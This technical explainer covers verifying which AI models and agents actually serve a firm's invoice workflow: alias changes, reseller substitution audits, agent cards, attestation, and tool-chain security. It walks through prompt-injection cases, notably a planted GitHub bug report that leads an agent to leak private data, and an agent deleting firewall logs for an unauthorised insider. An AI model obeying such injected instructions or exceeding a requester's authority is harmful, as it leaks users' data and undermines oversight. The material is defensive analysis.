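Even a fixed model name identifies only part of the system that produces an answer. Anthropic keeps a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, constant for each identifier, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts behaving differently. OpenAI made such a change in March 2026, when it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. If the invoice agent had used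 that model to read scanned invoices, it might have read some digits differently after the fix, probably more accurately, under the same model name.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, in guidance for customers with access to its cybersecurity models, also warns that the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. A consultant who tests an alias from one account may therefore be testing a different model from the one a client receives.

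Customers who use an alias should at least be able to find out which model answered. Developers' accounts differ on whether Gemini allows this. In the forum post *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a developer complained that the response from Google's cloud platform only repeated the alias. A reply in another thread, *Inconsistent Model Name*, says that the response data name the specific model, but that thread concerns Google's separate Gemini API, so both may be right. The first developer also tried to identify the model by sending the same seven prompts to the alias and to several models. The alias's answers exactly matched those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on five prompts and those of Gemini 3 Flash on four, so the test was largely inconclusive.

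### When another model answers

A provider may also send a request to a different model based on the request's content. In early 2026, OpenAI did this automatically for some users of GPT-5.3-Codex. *Cyber Safety* explains that OpenAI used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request logs showed which model had responded, but at first only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice. More recently, OpenAI has shown some users a message about additional safety checks and let them choose whether to retry with a faster model.

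Anthropic makes the switch optional for developers who use its programming interface. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how it works:

1. A safety classifier declines a request to the model the developer named.
2. If the developer has switched on fallback, Anthropic runs the request on another model. The developer can name up to three acceptable models or let Anthropic choose.
3. The response names the model that answered and contains a marker at the point where the models changed.
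4. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation usually go directly to the second model.

The response in the fourth step contains no marker because no model declined that request. A program that looks only for the marker would detect the first substitution and miss the rest, so it should read the model's name in every response.

Harmless cybersecurity work sometimes triggers the classifiers, so a supplier's invoice for a test of the firm's network defences could do so too. A model that the administrator never tried might then match the invoice to its purchase order. The administrator can prevent this by leaving fallback off, or by naming a second model and testing both. In the Claude apps, by contrast, Anthropic switches models by default and labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

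### Buying a model through an intermediary

Many customers reach models through an intermediary, which adds another step to resolution. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, chooses a provider for each request based on price, speed and reliability. By default, it switches to a backup provider if the first is unavailable. Customers can set the order of providers and turn off the backups. Without those settings, two requests for the same openly published model may run on different companies' computers.

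Providers don't all run a model in the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, classified 36 endpoints, or service addresses, for two openly published models on OpenRouter. Ten used heavily compressed weights, documented adding their own instructions, or ignored the customer's randomness setting. A review of a model at one endpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the same model at another, though none of these practices is necessarily dishonest.

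Some resellers don't disclose where they send requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services by sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with a database of known models. This process, called fingerprinting, pointed to the wrong model at 11 of the 24 endpoints. At two of the resellers, for instance, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

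In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the same method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so the method's errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. However, four of the 11 pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to substitute. Careless routing may explain some of the results. The three resellers weren't a random sample, so 11 in 24 doesn't estimate the rate among intermediaries in general.

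A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee that a service performs like the original either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

### Testing which model an API serves

Fingerprinting tries to name the model. Another approach asks only whether two sources of text behave alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of this kind:

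1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the API, the interface through which a provider sells access. That makes 250 replies from each.
3. Measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same word fragment or character.
4. Combine the average similarities between replies to the same prompt:

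`distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(trusted, API)`

5. Work out how large this distance would be by chance if both sets came from the same model, and flag the API if the real distance is larger than almost all of those values.

If the two sources are the same, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from one source, and the terms cancel on average. A test's power is its chance of flagging an endpoint that differs. With ten replies per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models with compressed weights or a hidden statistical watermark in their text. It almost always detected a switch to a different model, except between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. It was much less likely to detect a small reduction in numerical precision.

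In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag meant that an endpoint's replies differed from those of Meta's published weights, which could be due to compression, a faulty setting or another model. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an unrelated model would. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

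A provider could defeat such a test by sending most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the ordinary differences between honest providers, and found that its power to detect a 10% substitution at 200 requests fell to zero. A rank-based test from 2025 did no better.

The proposed replacement scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for anything that shifts the whole batch, such as a different randomness setting, and then counts the replies that still look out of place. With 200 requests and 10% of replies coming from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting it never detected an older Qwen model served by Qwen's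 own developer, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the method can't be used to check Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Other recent tests don't need the weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings and uses the answers as a fingerprint. The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to another model. *KBF* (2026) compares an intermediary with the official service by probing the limits of what a model knows. It detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints, but with so few honest endpoints, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

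Providers have other ways to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work on compressed models, randomised substitution and benchmark evasion, in which a provider treats test questions differently from ordinary requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that closely related models are hard to distinguish in any case, because their behaviour overlaps. Prompts that resemble the firm's normal work are harder for a provider to recognise as tests and also measure what the firm cares about.

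If the firm buys its model directly from the developer, it has no independent copy to compare with. It can still save a set of replies when it approves the model and repeat the test later, as Gao and colleagues suggest. A difference would show that something had changed since March, but not whether it was the model or the systems around it.

### Downloaded models need two pins

The firm could avoid much of this by downloading an openly published model and running it on its own machines. It would then have files to pin: the weights, which are numbers, and the loading code, which arranges those numbers into a working model. But the loading code is a program, so it can also do anything else that a program can do.

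Hugging Face's Transformers library already includes loading code for common models. Other models come with their own Python code, which the library runs only if the user allows it. The weights and the code may even be in different repositories, so the library accepts a separate pin for each:

```python
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/invoice-model",
    revision="commit-of-the-weights",
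    trust_remote_code=True,
    code_revision="commit-of-the-code",
)
```

If the code is in a separate repository and the firm leaves out the last line, the library fetches the newest code each time it checks. The weights stay as the reviewer approved them, but whoever controls that repository can change the code that loads them. Both pins should be full commit hashes, which also protect the firm if a stranger takes over an abandoned model name.

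The format of the weights also matters, because pickle, an older Python format, can execute code when a file is opened. A file that appears to hold only weights may therefore also be a program. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. The firm should prefer it, and should use a model that needs no custom code if one works well enough. The Transformers library and its dependencies still need a lock file, like any other Python software. The firm can't learn how the model will behave from these pins or by reading billions of numbers, so it has to test the model on invoices. It can then keep using the same weights for as long as it likes.

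### What an agent card contains

The partner agent is harder to examine than a model because it chooses its own tools. Agents from different companies can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that describes the agent and how to reach it. A shortened card for the credit-information company might look like this:

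```json
{
  "name": "Supplier check",
  "description": "Judges whether a supplier is genuine.",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agent.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "check-supplier",
    "name": "Check a supplier",
    "description": "Compares a name with its bank details.",
    "tags": ["suppliers"]
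  }]
}
```

The skills here are short descriptions of services, not the packages of instructions that an agent loads. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, a client uses the first listed interface that it supports, so the card also determines where the supplier's details go.

Anyone who can alter the card can therefore redirect the requests. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The protocol lets operators sign their cards to prevent this. Signing and checking are both optional in the A2A software that AG2's *Card Signing* documents, so a client may not check the signatures even if an operator signs every card.

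Even a valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key approved the card, not who that holder is. The signature can include the address of the key needed to check it, so a client that accepts any address would accept an impostor's card with an impostor's key. Ghumare notes that the protocol leaves the client to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The finance manager could address this for the partner agent by getting the key's address from the credit-information company when signing the contract.

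The signature covers only what is on the card. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required and optional fields, and none of them names the agent's model, its tools or the other agents it uses. This omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that may be opaque to one another, so that companies can work together without revealing how their systems are built. The credit-information company could replace its model and half its tools without changing the card, and the signature would still be valid. The `version` field would show the change only if the company chose to update it.

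### A supplier check that passes through further agents

Suppose the invoice agent asks the partner agent whether a new supplier, Northfield Paper, is genuine. The partner agent asks a second agent, run by a data broker, whether the company exists and who its directors are. The data broker's agent then asks a third agent, run by a small payments start-up, whether the bank account belongs to Northfield Paper. The start-up's agent uses a hosted model through an alias, which the provider pointed to a newer model last week. The newer model is more likely to treat "Northfield Paper Ltd" and "Northfield Papers Trading" as the same company. It reports a match, and the agents pass the answer "genuine" back to the firm.

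| Agent | What the firm knows | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Partner agent | Its operator, its card and its answer | The contract and the firm's own records |
| Data broker's agent | Perhaps the broker's name | A list of subcontractors, if the contract requires one |
| Start-up's agent | Nothing | |
| Model behind the alias | Nothing | |

The credit-information company knows little more than the firm does about the last two rows, because its contract is with the data broker. Each operator can see only the next operator in the chain, yet whether the payment would go to the right account depended on the start-up's model.

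A technical record of the request would have the same gaps. A2A tasks have identifiers, so the firm can match its question to the partner agent's answer. But Ghumare notes that a single request can pass through several systems, each with its own records. The firm would need three companies to cooperate to reconstruct what happened.

The firm might learn about a more distant agent if that agent needed permission. In A2A, an agent can pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval, and each agent can pass the request up to its caller. The clerk might then see a request to authorise an account lookup at a start-up that the contract never mentioned. The firm should call the credit-information company before anyone approves such a request. If the clerk supplies a credential, it should go directly to the agent that needs it, because any agent that relayed it could read it.

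### Remote attestation

Each of the gaps so far exists because an operator can replace software without the client noticing. Remote attestation addresses this by having the operator's hardware report which code it loaded. For the payments server, it would work roughly like this:

1. The bank starts the server in a protected area of a processor, which computes a digest of the code as it loads.
2. The firm's client sends a fresh random number, so that the bank can't reply with an old report.
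3. The processor signs a report that contains the digest, the random number and a key for the connection.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the digest with an approved one.
5. If both checks pass, the client sends the payment details over the connection that uses the reported key.

This would make the bank's address work almost like a version pin. A new version of the server would have a new digest, and the client would stop until somebody approved the change.

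The report proves that a genuine processor loaded certain code. The code's digest is useful only if someone has reviewed the code and can build it from source to get the same digest. Otherwise the firm knows only that the bank is running the same unreviewed program as before. A hosted model would also need a digest of its weights, because the code could load different weights after the processor has measured the code. The report doesn't cover what happens to data that the server passes to another company.

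The firm also has to trust the chip maker's design and keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine. Physical attacks matter here because the operator whose honesty is in question usually houses the machine.

Apple uses attestation at scale in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too large for its phones and laptops. Apple publishes the software images, and a device sends data only to servers that prove they are running a published image. But Apple controls both the devices and the servers. Attestation appears rare among agent services from different companies. The agent card has no standard field for an attestation report, although an operator could add one as an extension, and neither Anthropic's page on model identifiers nor OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra offers such a report. Zhang,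 Jiang and colleagues mention earlier research that evaluated protected hardware as a way to verify models, but their own audit had to rely on the resellers' answers.

A provider could instead attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the stated model produced it, which doesn't depend on a chip maker. Gao and colleagues cite an example in which producing the proof for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes, so the method was not practical for large language models.

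### Contracts, notices and repeated tests

Without attestation, the firm has to combine weaker kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A duty to disclose, and someone to hold responsible | A breach that nobody discovers |
| Change notice | Time to test before a change | Any change the operator doesn't announce |
| Repeated test | Evidence about replies to the firm's own cases | Rare errors, and anything that never appears in a reply |
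| Remote attestation | The identity of the code that loaded | Flaws in that code, and calls to other services |

A contract is most useful with the bank, which has regulators and assets, so the firm has a realistic chance of recovering its money if a faulty update sends it to the wrong account. The contract for the partner agent should require a list of every company that handles the request, and notice before the list changes. European data-protection law already imposes a similar duty on companies that process personal data for others. The list would show that the start-up is involved, but not which model it uses.

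Providers differ widely in how much notice they give. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, which is enough if the firm using the model reads the email and has its tests ready. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a June 2026 notice about image models that would be removed in December. For new versions of `chat-latest`, OpenAI's changelog has an entry for the day of the change but no promise of advance warning.

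The tests can be simple, but they need enough cases. Suppose the current model mismatches 2% of invoices and its replacement would mismatch 8%. With 40 old invoices, the firm should expect about one error from the current model and three from the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 invoices, it should expect four and 16, which is much less likely to be chance. The firm could run the larger set whenever it receives a notice, and once a month in case a notice never comes.

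The supplier check needs test cases with known answers, including some that should fail. Once a month, the finance manager could submit a few long-standing suppliers, a company that doesn't exist, and a real supplier with someone else's account number. If the partner agent approves the invented company, the manager will have good reason to stop relying on that agent, even without knowing which of the agents made the mistake.

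## Why approving each tool does not approve the combination

Even if the partner agent passes its monthly tests and every other component is the exact version somebody reviewed, the invoice agent can still leak the firm's data. It can pass information from one approved tool to another in a way nobody considered.

An agent can leak private data by combining three tools, even if the administrator had a good reason to approve each one. Suppose the ledger tool reads private invoices, the enquiries tool reads messages that anyone can send through the firm's website, and the firm uses the email tool to write to suppliers. If a message contains instructions and the model follows them, the agent may look up the unpaid invoices and email the list to a stranger, while all three tools work as their definitions describe.

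Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, so a reviewer who checked the tools two at a time could approve every pair and still miss it.

### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated such a leak through GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration account had a public repository, where anyone can report a bug, and several private ones. The user asked the agent to look at the open bug reports, one of which contained instructions for the agent. The agent then read the private repositories and copied details, including the names of private projects and the user's salary, into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could see them.

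Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. Nothing compared where the information came from with where the agent was sending it. Claude Desktop, the host application, asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a user who read the last prompt carefully might have refused. But many users choose "Always Allow", and a prompt about one call includes little information about earlier calls.

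Three repairs followed, and each covers a different part of the route:

- Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it also stops an agent from copying a fix between two of its owner's projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules.
- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a check for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. A salary is neither, so it would pass.
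- In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds bug reports and comments in public repositories if their authors have no permission to change the code. GitHub also began removing hidden text by default, though instructions in plain sight remain.

Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Lockdown mode comes close to solving it for users who can accept the mode's restrictions, because it removes most text written by outsiders. It does not help a maintainer who wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public.

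### A secure device that leaks when somebody connects it

Researchers designing computers to handle military secrets met the same difficulty in the 1980s. One of their goals was noninterference, which means that the actions of users with access to secrets do not affect what other users can see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, found that some properties of this kind can hold for two systems separately but fail when the systems are connected.

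Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. A device takes two secret inputs, `H1` and `H2`, and mixes them with a random key using XOR, an operation that gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. It publishes the result, `L`, and sends a copy of the key to a secret output, `H3`:

```text
L  = H1 xor H2 xor key
H3 = key
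```

Someone who sees only `L` learns nothing, because the key is random. But if an engineer connects `H3` to `H2`, the key cancels itself out:

```text
L = H1 xor key xor key = H1
```

The secret input is now public, and the device is the same one that was provably secure on its own.

The problem comes from feedback, where an output returns as an input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference is preserved when components are combined without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a property called restrictiveness, which is preserved with or without feedback. Ordinary theories of composition don't settle these questions. As Mantel (2002) explains in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, information flow depends on everything a system might do, so no single run can show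 that the system is secure.

An agent creates feedback between tools, since each tool's result can affect the inputs of every later call. Developers of MCP servers don't normally prove that their tools satisfy restrictiveness or a similar property.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) similarly proves that two AI agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together if the goal requires several capabilities at once, and that checking pairs of capabilities can miss this. The paper concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. That is correct for a firm that checks nothing else, but the older results show that designers can get a guarantee by choosing a stronger property or restricting how the parts connect.

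### How many chains 30 tools allow

A firm might try to review the combinations themselves. With 30 tools, there are 435 pairs and 24,360 ordered chains of three different tools:

```text
pairs:            30 × 29 / 2  = 435
chains of three:  30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360
```

The order matters because an agent can leak an invoice in an email only if it reads the invoice first. Thirty tools is not unusual, since two groups of tools on GitHub's server already load 27, according to GitHub. With that many tools, one person spending ten minutes per chain would need about two years of full-time work to review every chain of three, and there are 657,720 chains of four. The agent chooses among them only while it is running, so the reviewer wouldn't know which to review first.

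Sorting the tools by what they can do is far less work. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, did this for 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, using a language model whose results people then checked:

| What the tool can do | Tools |
|---|---|
| Take in content from outside | 487 |
| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data out | 190 |
| All three | 2 |

Only two tools have every ability in the combination on their own, but there are more than 37 million ways to pick one tool with each ability. The researchers assembled ten chains, mostly from popular servers, and tested each ten times with planted instructions. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 attempts, and individual chains leaked between zero and eight times out of ten. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may resist such instructions more often, though the tool count doesn't depend on the model.

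### Combining the tools' policies

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor automates this kind of sorting. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and published it in July 2026 in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. They cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. That study used a program designed to find multi-tool vulnerabilities, so they probably make up a smaller share of all vulnerabilities.

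Every tool needs a policy written in a standard form. It gives the highest sensitivity of the data the tool handles, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. It also records whether that data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, where on the network it may run, how long a session may last, and which security controls apply. Before the agent starts, the compositor merges these policies into what the researchers call the most restrictive set:

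1. It looks for contradictions, such as one policy that forbids sending data outside and another that permits work on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool has. A single "deny" outweighs any number of "allows".
3. It gives the session the highest sensitivity of any tool, and applies any ban on sending data out to all of them. It refuses a set that includes both a tool for Confidential or Restricted data and a tool that sends data out. It also refuses a set whose tools have no network zone in common.
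4. It checks the merged controls against the merged data flow, in case one tool's "deny" forbids something that another tool does.

Because every step keeps the stricter value, adding a tool can never loosen the rules. The compositor has to examine the whole set, because checking tools in pairs can miss conflicts here too. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone but no zone allows all three.

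Once the agent is running, the compositor tracks the data it touches. Each file or record has its own sensitivity label, and the session's level can rise but not fall:

`session level = max(session level, level of the data just read)`

In one of the researchers' scenarios, an agent reads public documents and then queries employees' salaries, which are Confidential and must not leave the organisation. The query succeeds, but when the agent next tries to upload something to the cloud, the compositor blocks the call and ends the session. It would do so even if the upload contained no salaries, because it tracks the session rather than individual facts.

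### What the compositor refuses

Schneider and colleagues used a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies to evaluate the checks that run before the agent starts. They tried every combination in two modes. Clearance mode, the default, requires every tool to have permission for the most sensitive data in the session. Taint mode drops that requirement but still prevents sensitive data from leaving.

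| Combinations | Number | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These are not detection rates, because the researchers ran no attacks, and a refused combination may be dangerous or may be one that somebody needs for work. The researchers also acknowledge that the clearance-mode figures depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread across the four levels. There is even less evidence for tracking data during a session, which they illustrated with only three scenarios. Under the published rules and labels, the compositor should have refused all three sessions at the start. That includes the harmless one, in which an agent reads public documents and posts a summary to Slack, because the catalogue's document reader has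 a Confidential label and Slack sends data out.

The invoice agent would have the same problem. It reads a confidential ledger and sends details to the bank and the credit-information company, so neither mode would let it start. The firm could label the bank's server as internal, but the compositor would then ignore anything else the agent sent there.

Schneider and colleagues defend strictness by arguing that a firm can correct an unnecessary refusal but cannot undo a leak. Correction is easier because each refusal shows which control caused it. The argument is convincing for salary records but weaker for routine payments, because a clerk whose agent keeps stopping may start copying the data by hand, where no check applies.

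### When a label is wrong

A label that is too loose is easy to miss because, unlike one that is too strict, it doesn't cause a refusal. The researchers' catalogue probably contains such a label. It lists the shell, a tool that runs any command, as internal-only, although an ordinary shell can send files over the network. In taint mode, the compositor accepts the shell alongside the document reader and wouldn't detect a command that uploaded a document. The label would be accurate only if something else blocked the shell's network access.

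Labels also need maintenance, because a new version of a tool may do more than the old one. Schneider and colleagues expect developers to write the policies, since they know their tools best. They also expect a central security team to set minimum levels, since developers tend to prefer permissive settings. For the ledger server, the administrator would have to check the label at each monthly update.

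Levels that only rise can also leave data labeled as more sensitive than it is, a problem military systems had decades ago. *Multilevel Security* describes "a chronic tendency for things to be overclassified" in systems where new files take the highest label of any possible input. The compositor's designers suggest dividing long jobs into shorter sessions, but this works only if results keep their labels between sessions. A new session starts at Public when nobody states how sensitive its input is, so if one session saved a summary of salaries without a label, the next could send it out.

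*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes protecting confidentiality, which keeps private data from reaching the wrong place, from protecting integrity, which keeps untrusted text from influencing tool calls. Even with perfect labels, the compositor would mainly protect confidentiality. If a message from the website led the agent to change a supplier's account number in the ledger, no private data would leave the firm and the session's level might never rise. Other systems, including CaMeL and Fides, restrict how outside data can influence an agent's actions, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

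### Fixing the permitted chains in advance

The firm could instead write down the few chains it wants and refuse everything else. For paying an invoice, the rule might be:

```text
read_invoice
then find_purchase_order
then check_supplier
then prepare_transfer, only to the account in the purchase order
```

The condition on the last line provides more protection than the order of the steps, because it prevents a transfer to an account number that came from a message. The rule also allows the one flow of confidential data that the job requires, a flow the compositor would block.

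A handwritten rule suits an agent with one job. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien* that it fails for a general assistant because the right action depends on the request. The agent should send money if the user asks for a refund, but not if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Their system, developed mainly at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task before the agent starts. That model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email cannot change the policy unless the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from such a source. Sapien then checks every call against the permitted sequence and, where the policy requires it, against earlier results.

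The researchers tested the policies under a harsh assumption, that an attacker already controls the agent completely. They asked whether the policy still permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, and compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools written for each task:

| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
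| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon, a set of longer office and programming tasks, is the better guide to unsafe combinations, because its attacks misuse tools that the user's task needs. A list of approved tools stopped only a third of these attacks. Most of the attacks that Sapien missed, such as putting a false statement in a report, depended on the meaning of a text, which ordinary code cannot judge.

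With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy. Some tasks failed because the policy's author guessed wrong about the data, for instance by requiring "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and writing the policy alone took more than the extra 131 seconds.

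Sapien's percentages are of attacks and the compositor's are of combinations, so comparing them cannot show which system is safer. The compositor always gives the same verdict on the same set of policies, but somebody has to label every tool correctly. Instead of those labels, Sapien relies on a model to write a sound policy for each task. It also assumes that tools behave as documented. A server that changed a tool's description after approval could therefore influence the policy, so the client would still need its stored digests.

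The firm knows every step of paying an invoice, so a handwritten chain is the best choice for that job. The compositor's labels fit better when staff ask the agent unplanned questions about the ledger. Answering those questions doesn't require anything to leave the firm, and a mistaken refusal delays staff by a few minutes.

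## Checking and containing components at run time

A digest stored in March protects the invoice agent in June only if a program compares it before the component runs. The same goes for signatures and approved lists, which do nothing until a program acts on them. The ledger server's journey from the registry to its first purchase order offers several places for a check:

| When | Check | What a pass means | What it leaves open |
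|---|---|---|---|
| After the download | Signature | An expected publisher signed these files | Whether the files do harm |
| After the download | Provenance record | A known build system made the files from a stated commit | Whether anyone read that commit |
| Before the server starts | Digest comparison | The files are the ones the reviewer approved | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Before each call | Policy check | The firm allows this action now | What the server does with the call |
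| While the server runs | Isolation | The server can reach only certain files and addresses | Harm within those limits |

### What a signature and a build record prove

Many projects now sign their releases with Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need to protect a private key for years. A developer or build system signs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can check which account signed which digest, and the account's owner can search the log for signatures they didn't make.

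A provenance record adds how the files came about. In-toto is a format for signed statements of this kind, and SLSA is a set of rules for what they must contain and how well the build system must protect them. Reduced to its essentials, the ledger server's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "file": "ledger_server-2.1.0.whl",
  "digest": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "builder": "the publisher's usual build service",
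  "source": "github.com/example/ledger-server",
  "commit": "7d02..."
}
```

The client checks the signature on the record, computes the digest of the downloaded file, and compares the builder and source with the ones it expects. The source comparison is easy to leave out, but the record is much less useful without it, because a copy of the project under a stranger's account can also have an accurate record. In LiteLLM's October compromise, the attackers pointed the real release process at their own copy of the code. An accurate record might have exposed this, but only if the client had the expected repository and commit to compare it with. In the March compromise, the attackers uploaded their files straight to PyPI. A client that required a record from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected those files, provided LiteLLM's ordinary releases had such records.

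Neither check involves reading or running the code, so a harmful component can pass both. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the version that copied users' emails as truthfully as the 15 clean ones. *ASI04*, an early draft of OWASP's entry on agentic supply chains, describes a case in which the publisher was honest. An attacker got a destructive instruction into the repository of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, and Amazon unknowingly released it in version 1.84.0 without an effective review of the change. The instruction did not work as intended. A signature and provenance record for that release would have correctly named Amazon and its repository.

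Signatures can still help the IT administrator choose the next release, whereas a digest comparison rejects every new release, good or bad. A signature from the expected publisher at least rules out releases from anyone else. The firm can therefore use signatures and provenance to decide which releases to consider each month, and digests to decide what runs between those reviews.

### Comparing files before the server starts

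The digests in a lock file normally cover packages as the registry distributes them. After installation, the server runs from unpacked files, which somebody could edit without changing any version number. To detect such edits, the firm can compute digests of the installed files on the day of the review and store them where neither the agent nor the server can write. Before each start, a program compares the files with the stored digests and then launches the server from those same files. An ordinary computer can process a few hundred megabytes a second, so the check should take about a second or less for most local servers.

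*ASI04* calls for such checks throughout run time, not only at installation. Repeating the comparison while the server is running has limited value, because the program may already have loaded its code into memory. A difference found on disk then mainly indicates what the server will load at its next start. Restarting the server every morning from checked files is an easy way to limit how long the running code and the checked files can differ.

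The list should also cover text that affects the agent's behaviour. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* illustrates OWASP's recommended controls with Biotrackr, a health-data application that has its own agent. Biotrackr loads its system prompt from a cloud configuration service. If somebody edited the prompt there directly, the agent would behave differently after its next restart, but the project's code history would show no change. For this reason, one of the controls is to pin prompts, tools and configurations by content hash.

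Biotrackr has only some of these protections, as Velida acknowledges. The project states an exact version for each direct package and fixes its 12 tools in code. But it identifies its base image by a version tag, `10.0`, whose contents can change, and Velida lists the setting that enforces a lock file as a recommended addition. The project shows that a developer who takes the guidance seriously enough to write about it may still leave gaps, though one project can't show how common such gaps are.

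### Deciding again at every call

The host starts the ledger server at 9:00, and every check passes. At 10:15, the administrator learns of a serious flaw in version 2.1.0 and withdraws approval for that version. If the client checks only at start-up, the server will keep answering requests until somebody closes the session.

To avoid this, the firm can route every tool call through a gateway, a program that applies the firm's rules before passing the call on. A rule for the ledger server could be:

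```text
allow find_purchase_order if
    the caller is the invoice agent
    and the running server's digest is on the current approved list
    and order_number has exactly eight digits
otherwise refuse
```

The program that launched the server sends the server's digest to the gateway. Once the administrator removes that digest from the list, the next call fails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about stale "allow" decisions. They recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request, and that an agent receive credentials only when it needs them for a high-impact action.

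Two of their hypothetical scenarios show why checking the agent's permissions isn't enough. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. In the other, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't allowed to delete them.

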